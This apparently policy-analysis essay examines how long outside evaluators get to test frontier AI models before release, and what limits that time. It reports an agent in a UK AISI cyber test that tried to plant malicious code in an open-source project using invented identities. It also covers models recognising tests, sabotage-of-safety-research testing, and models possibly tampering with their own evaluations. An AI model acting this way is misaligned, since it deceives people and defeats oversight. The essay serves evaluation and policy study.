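A developer could let evaluators follow a model through training from inside the company instead of handing over checkpoints. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them.

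Evaluators of biological risk have received much less access. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators, where it does narrowly defined work and needs approval to publish. Its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. METR published its reviews of two other parts of that report on October 20 and November 5, by which time Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Reviews like these can improve the company's reasoning about future models, but they come too late to lengthen the testing of current ones.

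Faculty, which built six of Anthropic's biological tasks, may work closer to the launch schedule, since its planned work with Anthropic includes model evaluations and adversarial testing. However, Faculty belongs to Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

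OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the first assessments concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use:

- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
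- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

This work shows that a company can host outsiders for months when their work isn't tied to a launch date, although none of it measures biological capabilities.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

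Embedding also ties up evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. At Anthropic, METR's team already works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can perhaps manage this separation, but in biology, where few people are qualified, a ban on working for two companies at once could leave some developers without a good evaluator.

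The most useful arrangement for biology would probably be a small embedded team that runs the same tests on every major checkpoint and notes which set-ups work best. A government evaluator could then begin its window with a tested set-up and a record of how the model had changed. It would still need its own time with the model, partly because it could not take its classified questions into an ordinary company office, and partly because a government should not depend entirely on evaluators the developer chose.

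### Dividing the work between the US and the UK

CAISI and UK AISI could also finish sooner by dividing the work. For example, CAISI could measure capabilities while UK AISI attacks the safeguards. They should still run a few of the same tests so that each can catch the other's mistakes. CAISI might not be able to share some of its classified material, but they could agree on who does what without it.

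Sharing works only if both governments get the model at the same time. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch.

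Testing in sequence leaves the second institute less time. If CAISI needs the first ten working days of a 20-day window, UK AISI has ten left. If the window is five days and CAISI needs all of them, UK AISI can begin only after release. The US government has since dropped the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But the White House made and withdrew the request within weeks, and could renew it just as quickly. Each institute should therefore be able to carry out the most important biological tests by itself, and treat the other's results as supplementary.

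### After release

Some work will be unfinished at launch, such as trials with people, new tests to follow up on a surprising result, and further attacks on the safeguards. Evaluators need to keep their special access to continue this work. With only the public product, they would face refusals again and, as Charnock and colleagues note, usage limits that may prevent them from collecting enough results. The agreement should require the developer to keep the released checkpoint and its helpful-only version available to them for a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if it replaces the model sooner.

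The developer and the government also need to agree on what happens if the evaluators find something serious in that time. Each should name a person to receive such findings, and the developer should have a deadline for responding, such as two working days. They can also agree in advance on a range of measures the developer might take, such as tightening the filters for one type of request, limiting biology questions to vetted users or, in the worst case, suspending the model.

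Without such a plan, a government may resort to the broadest restriction. The US government interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 in June and took about three weeks to restore it, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). The interruption affected even users who had never asked about anything dangerous. A narrower measure would have been less disruptive if one had been ready.

A newer American rule may help a little. On October 9, the Trump administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The government would then learn of some problems that developers find. But when an evaluator finds a biological danger, telling the developer and getting it to act still depend on the testing agreement.

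Findings that arrive after an open-weight model's release can still improve the next evaluation, even though the model can't be withdrawn. If a trial shows two months after launch that novices do much better with a particular tool, evaluators can add that tool to their standard set-up and retest the old model with it, so that they can compare it fairly with the next one.

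## How much time evaluators have had, and what was left undone

Government evaluators have worked much closer to the 5-day schedule than to the 20-day one. Their publicly reported evaluation times for named models range from three working days to about eight days, and only two of those evaluations definitely covered biology.

Anthropic describes outside tests in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For other models, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects figures from the reports of developers and evaluators. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The list matches the two system cards, but readers should check its other figures against the original reports before relying on them.

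### Windows for government evaluators

In the table, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 row comes from miclchen, and the Opus and Mythos Preview rows come from Anthropic. The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release | Subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
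| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week, from September 22 | Misalignment | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | Biology | Topics, but no result |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days, from November 13 | Sabotage of AI safety research | No sabotage found |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | CAISI | One week | Biology | Topics, but no result |
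| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Cybersecurity | New software flaws found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Sabotage of AI safety research | No sabotage found |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unnamed government organisations | Not given | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, loss of control, manipulation | Anthropic used the results in its risk assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | UK AISI | None | – | – |

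UK AISI may have done more biology than the table suggests. In both Opus cards, Anthropic lists safeguards and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the areas that CAISI and UK AISI covered between them, but it does not say which institute tested what, or for how long. CAISI's two weeks on Opus 4.6 may also have run at the same time, with different people working on biology and cybersecurity.

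UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, either because of the White House policy described earlier or at least while it was in force. American evaluators did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The figures for Mythos Preview would be especially useful, because it was a large step up from Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on February 24, 2026, at least five weeks before the launch. In its account of the outside testing, Anthropic doesn't say when in those weeks the government organisations got access. If they had started when the staff did, they could have had a 20-day window without delaying the launch.

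### Private evaluators for comparison

Private evaluators have often had about a week too, though METR has sometimes had two or three weeks. These figures are from miclchen, except the dates for Apollo Research, which are from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days |
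| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first access 12 days before release |
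| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

SecureBio, the only one of these three that specialises in biology, had eight days, close to what CAISI had for the Opus models.

METR's work on GPT-5 shows that a developer can provide a much longer window, even for one of its most important launches. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. There are 20 weekdays from July 10 to the day before release, which just meets the EU Code of Practice's minimum. METR may have had fewer days, because it isn't clear whether it kept access until the end.

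The listed windows don't establish that evaluators have been given less time over the years. Two windows from 2024 look long. OpenAI gave outside red teamers versions of GPT-4o from early March, about two and a half months before the launch on May 13, and Google gave outside groups Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". But the GPT-4o figure covers the whole programme, and an individual red teamer may have had the model for only a few days. METR had 6 days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The list includes no model released after April 2026, so it can't show whether windows have become longer since then.

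### How to read a published window

A figure for testing time may describe how long evaluators had access to a model or how long they worked on it. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. The institute therefore had seven days of access but only five working days, and it had to finish in time for Anthropic to read the results. Charnock and colleagues describe this window as less than a week in one place and as one week in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a difference of a day or two between figures is too small to support conclusions.

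Some apparent disagreements may come from different ways of counting. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work spanned 15 days, and METR reported three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both organizations may have been describing the same period. The eight days that UK AISI spent on Opus 4.5 could also be calendar days or working days. If they were calendar days, the testing ended on Thursday, November 20, after six working days; if they were working days, it ended on launch day.

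The number of days also leaves out how many people did the work. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator has the same staff however long the window is, so more days always mean more expert hours. This assumption works for comparing two windows for one evaluator, but not for comparing evaluators. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 during their eight days. According to miclchen, Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts working on GPT-5 over several weeks. miclchen also points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester. CAISI hasn't published how many people took part in its biological red teaming, so outsiders can't convert its 2–3 days into expert hours.

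UK AISI tested early snapshots of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The final Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and mentioned somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected UK AISI's result to hold for the released model. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI itself confirmed afterwards that its findings seemed to apply to the final version. It is better for the evaluators to make this judgement, because they know their tests well enough to tell whether a change matters and they don't have a product to launch.

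Sometimes the version makes a large difference. In May 2026, about a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In 3 out of 10 attempts, the new checkpoint completed a range that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both checkpoints were called "Mythos Preview", so a reader who saw only that name and a number of days would not know which checkpoint the number referred to.

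Safeguards can also differ in ways the product name doesn't show. Anthropic blocks biology tasks in Claude Fable 5 but not in Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model, so an evaluator who spent a week with Fable 5 would have learned about the filters but little about the model's knowledge of biology.

Finally, the published windows are not a random sample. For many models, nobody disclosed how long outside testing lasted. Evaluators have more reason to mention the time when it was too short, which would make the published windows shorter than is typical, and developers have more reason to mention it when it was generous. I would not assume that these effects cancel out, so the figures can't support a claim about the average window across the industry.

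### What the evaluators did with the time

In its week with Opus 4.5, CAISI tested whether the model could suggest accurate biology protocols and propose novel, creative ideas for biological threats. With Opus 4.6, it worked with other parts of the US government to assess whether the model's ideas were actionable for biology experts in a national security context. These are sensible questions for red teaming, and they concern experts more than novices. But without the results, the number of experts or the model version they used, readers learn only that the work took place.

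In Anthropic's trial with Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists had four days to write a single protocol for reconstructing a virus. CAISI's 2–3 days of red teaming would have been too short to repeat that exercise, let alone to compare people with and without the model.

CAISI could still have contributed knowledge that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.5 would substantially help a state weapons programme. It explained that restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities would matter to them. Government experts with clearances know more about this, and might need only a few days to see that an answer which looks harmless to a company biologist would solve a real problem for a weapons programme, or that an alarming one would not. Three months later, Anthropic described the same uncertainty about Opus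 4.6, so CAISI's first week had not resolved it, at least not in a way the company could publish.

Much more is public about CAISI's cyber work on Opus 4.6. CAISI ran hundreds of challenges, had specialists use the model on real tasks over several days, and found previously unknown flaws in both open and closed software. The analyses used tens of millions of tokens. If that is the total, even 99 million tokens spread over 200 challenges comes to less than 500,000 per challenge. That is enough for simple challenges but small for long ones, given that performance in the UK AISI cyber test described earlier was still improving well above 10 million tokens. CAISI may therefore have underestimated the model, even though it found real flaws.

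UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 show how much preparation helps. By November 2025, the institute had built its own test environment on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models' behaviour. In February it used that environment to measure how often Opus 4.6 sabotaged or refused safety research and how well the model recognised a test, and to compare it with two older models. It produced at least as many figures in three days as it had earlier in eight. A short window was enough to repeat a prepared test on a new model, but both times the institute tested only one route to harm, the sabotage of AI safety research.

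Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. It found no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs contained so many remarks about apparently being tested that Apollo doubted the results meant much. Apollo expected that developing the new experiments it needed would take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

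UK AISI saw the same model mention a test in only 2.3% of interactions. The two organisations used different tests and perhaps different checkpoints, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the realism of UK AISI's environment probably explains some of the gap. Even in that environment, when UK AISI showed the model one real and one simulated conversation, it could identify the simulated one 80% of the time. It was better than older models at telling them apart, but mentioned its suspicions less often.

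Apollo made a good decision. A report of "no extreme misalignment found" would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as a clearance. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's explanation, including the statement that the testing provides no evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### What was still missing

Apollo did not have time to build new tests, and SecureBio had no helpful-only version of GPT-5.5. METR had one of the longer testing windows, but it still described its work on o3 and o4-mini as having lasted "only three weeks".

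UK AISI raised a different problem, which is that a model might do something harmful so rarely that a test never catches it. If a model does it in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that would still be plausible after a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the real rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs and ten times the computing time. The same calculation applies to biological safeguards. If a filter fails once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 300 attempts has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure, while a patient attacker can keep trying. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that can recognise tests may behave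 differently in them, and extra runs do not fix that.

Mistakes in the tests themselves are harder to notice, and the developers' own experience suggests that evaluators with a week will miss some. Anthropic has far more access to its models than any outsider, but it still skipped one of the 40 challenges in a public cyber benchmark when it tested Opus 4.5, and three when it tested Opus 4.6, because of problems with infrastructure and timing.

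More errors came to light after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. While testing Mythos Preview, the company found that a bug in its tests of AI research ability had limited models to 200,000 tokens of working memory, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and corrected the scores, but its conclusions did not change. About two months after reporting Opus 4.6's results on the six short biology tasks from Faculty, Anthropic also dropped those tasks, partly because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored.

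Anthropic also admits that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it isn't confident that it found them all. An outside team that has only Monday to Friday to test a model and report has little chance of finding such an error, unless the error already showed up in a rehearsal.

### Whether a finding changed a release

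No published account of CAISI's or UK AISI's work on the models in the first table describes a biological finding that delayed or restricted a release. There may have been one, since CAISI's biological results are not public and a developer could have acted on them quietly, but outsiders cannot point to a case where a week of government testing for biological risk affected a release.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a restricted release, but Anthropic restricted it largely because of the cyber abilities it found in its own tests. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

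Ticong reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, but gives no detail of what the reviewers tested or found.

Evaluators have had a more visible effect on safeguards. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards and data from its filters. The researchers looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed them in response. The researchers could do this because they had access throughout development.

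Some findings prompted action on things other than the model. CAISI planned to report the software flaws it found with Opus 4.6 to the software's maintainers, who could fix them whatever happened to the model. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a person rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The finding made later tests safer, but it came after Mythos 5 had launched.

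One reason late findings rarely alter a launch may be that developers have only a few working days to act on them. METR finished testing o1-preview on Monday, September 9, 2024, and OpenAI launched it that Thursday, with two working days in between. For GPT-5, three working days separated METR's preliminary results from the release. If UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 were calendar days, Anthropic had one working day, a Friday, after testing ended and before the Monday launch.

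A developer can postpone a launch within a day if it is willing to, but a day is too short to repair a filter and have it retested. The 20-day schedule sets aside five days for repair and retesting. The gap between testing and launch was well short of that in all three of these cases.

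## What keeps windows short, and how that affects judgement

To give evaluators 20 working days instead of five, a developer has to hand over a checkpoint earlier or launch later. Both have drawbacks for the developer, and evaluators cannot require either.

### Release pace

Companies now launch frontier models much more often than they did a few years ago. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. The article does not name the tracker or explain which models it counts.

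Roughly checked against release dates, a median of 49 days is plausible if the tracker counted most major launches. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5.1 came 84 days after Mythos 5, so successive versions of one model were more than two months apart. The gap is much shorter when every major launch is counted, because Opus 5.5 came only 21 days after Mythos 5.1.

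The EU Code of Practice's minimum window of 20 business days is 28 calendar days, or 57% of a 49-day gap between releases. In 2023 the same window would have taken up 16% of the gap. The table also shows the average number of windows an evaluator would have open at once if five developers all released models at that pace.

| | 170-day gap (2023) | 49-day gap (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap, 5 working days | 4% | 14% |
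| Share of the gap, 20 working days | 16% | 57% |
| Windows open at once, 5 working days | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Windows open at once, 20 working days | 0.8 | 2.9 |

The number of open windows is

$$\frac{\text{developers}\times\text{window length}}{\text{gap between releases}}=\frac{5\times 28}{49}\approx 2.9$$

CAISI has agreements with five developers. If all five released models at this pace, it would need about three full teams to give every model 20 working days, and more when launches fell close together. With one-week windows, a single team could almost keep up. Short windows therefore suit an understaffed evaluator as well as a hurried developer, and longer ones would achieve little if the same few biologists had to cover three models at once. The real workload is lower, because not all five companies release models this often and some models need only a brief check.

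Faster progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. UK AISI planned to use one cyber test for several months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the tests to last much longer. Evaluators have to build replacements between windows, and frequent launches leave them less time to do it.

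This pressure is visible when an evaluator publishes its findings on one model after the next has launched, when a developer relies on an older model's results without checking that they still apply, or when a company that used to allow more time for testing now allows little. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026) objects that even Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days.

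### Competition

A developer that waits while a rival launches may lose customers and attention. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that this pressure was already affecting safety tests. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had days to assess new models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. A person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

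OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts may be partly right. Automation speeds up question sets and agent tasks, but it does little for open-ended probing by experts, which is how a tester might find something unexpected after two months. The sources were anonymous, and their comparison was rough, since the longer figure may cover a whole testing programme. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so the shortest windows did not apply to everyone. The article is good evidence that people inside the process felt rushed in early 2025, but it does not show how much testing time OpenAI allows now.

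The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause covers safeguards, not testing time, but a company allowed to relax its safeguards in response to a rival could also feel pressure to shorten its testing.

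The clearest sign of competition would be a developer bringing a launch forward after a rival's announcement, or keeping its launch date when evaluators got the model late. But outsiders seldom know the original dates. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on September 22, 2026, which looks like competition but could be a coincidence. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept releasing models, which is some evidence against competitive pressure.

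### Dependence on the companies

Evaluators might push harder for time if they had a right to it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that "companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. He attributes short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks partly to this.

Some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. This can reduce how much testing they can do in a window, even if its dates stay the same. The main run of 50 agent tasks in the earlier schedule takes three and a half days at 500,000 tokens a minute. If four organisations share that limit equally, each needs almost 14 days, which leaves little time for anything else in a 20-day window.

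Developers can also influence what evaluators look for. SecureBio notes that companies often set the scope of testing themselves and that no rule requires them to act on the findings. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may accept a narrow scope or soften its criticism of a short testing window.

Chan's remarks explain why evaluators might hold back, but they do not show that any evaluator has softened a result. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and METR publicly described its time with o3 as "only three weeks". Both have worked with major developers since. Still, the public would not know if an evaluator kept quiet to protect its access, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that evaluators had enough time. Better evidence would be a report that names the tests evaluators asked to run but could not, or a report that criticises a developer who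 then gives the evaluators access to its next model.

Government evaluators are dependent in a different way. CAISI sits in the same department that restricted Claude Fable 5, so companies have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it. UK AISI needs the goodwill of American companies and, as it found in September 2026, of the American government.

### Several governments in a queue

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US testing was complete, according to the Politico report that Mint summarises. A senior official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026)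 reports. OpenAI declined to comment.

The best-documented effect is on Mythos 5.1. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI had not received the model, which Anthropic described as available only to a set of American organisations. ITPro reported that the restriction also covered the models that both companies launched on September 22, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or the Americans finished early enough to leave the British some time.

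On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit, 2026) treats this as a reversal of American policy. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the UK as keeping its access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

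After Mythos 5.2, the institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI. TRT Haber reports that the findings came out about two weeks after the public launch, though the Prime Minister had seen them beforehand.

The American reason for going first applies much more to cybersecurity than to biology, where officials have no systems to repair before British scientists start testing the model. In principle, a developer could let UK AISI begin its biological tests with the cyber filters on, then remove them once the American review was over. The institute would have to check that the filters did not interfere with biological tasks that involve programming.

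Observers can tell whether a queue is reducing an evaluator's testing time only if they know the date each institute got working access. If a developer thanks unnamed "government partners" in a launch announcement, readers may not learn that one institute had three weeks of access and another had none.

### How deadlines affect decisions

Time pressure also affects how people interpret evidence. The closest well-studied case is drug approval in the United States. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews by set dates. Since then, the target has mostly been about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one.

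In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then more often had safety problems later.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
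| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would put the share for drugs approved just before a deadline at about 10%. This estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and the interval runs from 2.6% to 36%.

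FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. A larger analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review.

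The link does not prove that haste caused the problems. A drug with doubtful evidence takes longer to review, so risky drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), partly answers this objection. They found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times had more reported adverse effects. The date of approval does not make a drug inherently riskier, although reviewers could still be clearing a backlog of difficult cases at those times.

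The comparison with AI holds for the final stage, when someone has incomplete evidence, an expected date and a choice between deciding and asking for more time. It is much weaker elsewhere:

- FDA reviewers mostly examine trials that a company has already completed, while AI evaluators have to produce much of their evidence during the window.
- The FDA can refuse approval, unlike CAISI or UK AISI.
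- Drug reviews last months, so a rushed final fortnight is a small part of the whole. It would be longer than most government evaluations of AI models.
- Researchers can count drug withdrawals years later. Nobody has a similar record of AI models that evaluators wrongly cleared for biological risk.

So the odds ratios don't measure how much riskier a hurried AI evaluation is, but the studies give a reason to check what happened in the last few days before a decision. If a question was open on Wednesday but had become "no significant concern" by Friday, a reader should look for the new evidence that settled it.

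### What Anthropic admits about time pressure

In a short passage of the Opus 4.6 system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic discusses using the model to debug its own tests. The worry is that a model with harmful goals could interfere with the software that measures it. Anthropic argues that this was not a significant risk because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent harmful goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

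The second reason is partly circular, because a model that had tampered with the tests could also have removed the evidence. This reason would be stronger if people, or a different model, had independently repeated the most important tests. Anthropic calls the problem structural and expects it to grow as models become more capable and "development timelines remain compressed". It says it is developing ways to reduce the risk.

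*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* goes further and claims that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That overstates what Anthropic admitted, at least for biology, where the company also used expert red teaming and a trial with human participants. But the commentary is right that time pressure and automation reinforce each other, because a team short of time hands more work to the model and has less time to check it.

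Anthropic's assessment of biological risk from Opus 4.6 is an example of a judgement that this pressure could affect. The model did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks, but in the trial with experts it was slightly less helpful, and participants who used it made slightly more critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons, but called the finding "less clear" than it would like.

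The conflict may have arisen because the trial was too small to detect an improvement, because the tasks measured skills that do not help people in practice, or because Opus 4.6 really was a worse adviser. A larger trial could help to separate these explanations, but it would take weeks or months. Anthropic released the model with the safeguards it already used for its leading models, which was a defensible choice, but the uncertainty did not delay the launch. When the evidence is mixed and the date is fixed, a developer that releases by default will treat a failure to establish that a model is dangerous much as it would treat a finding that the model is safe.

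As a check on this, a separate internal team at Anthropic reviews and criticises the capability report before the chief executive and another senior official decide. Outsiders could judge how well this works if Anthropic published the reviewers' objections and how long they had to review the report.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Governments can make hurried decisions too. On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. By Friday evening, the US government had restricted both.

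According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic does not give the US government's share of those hours.

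*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release date several times and the government had not objected. According to *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* (The Decoder, 2026), officials complained afterwards that Anthropic had not waited for a clearinghouse that could have approved the release. The clearinghouse did not exist yet, because the order that called for it was only a week old. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have raised no objection to the date and still expected to be asked for approval.

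#### From a phone call to a ban

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces what followed to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

Press accounts differ on what happened the next day. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also repeats a claim by a source familiar with the company's position that Anthropic was suddenly given 90 minutes to do so and had not heard of any national security threat before then.

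The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

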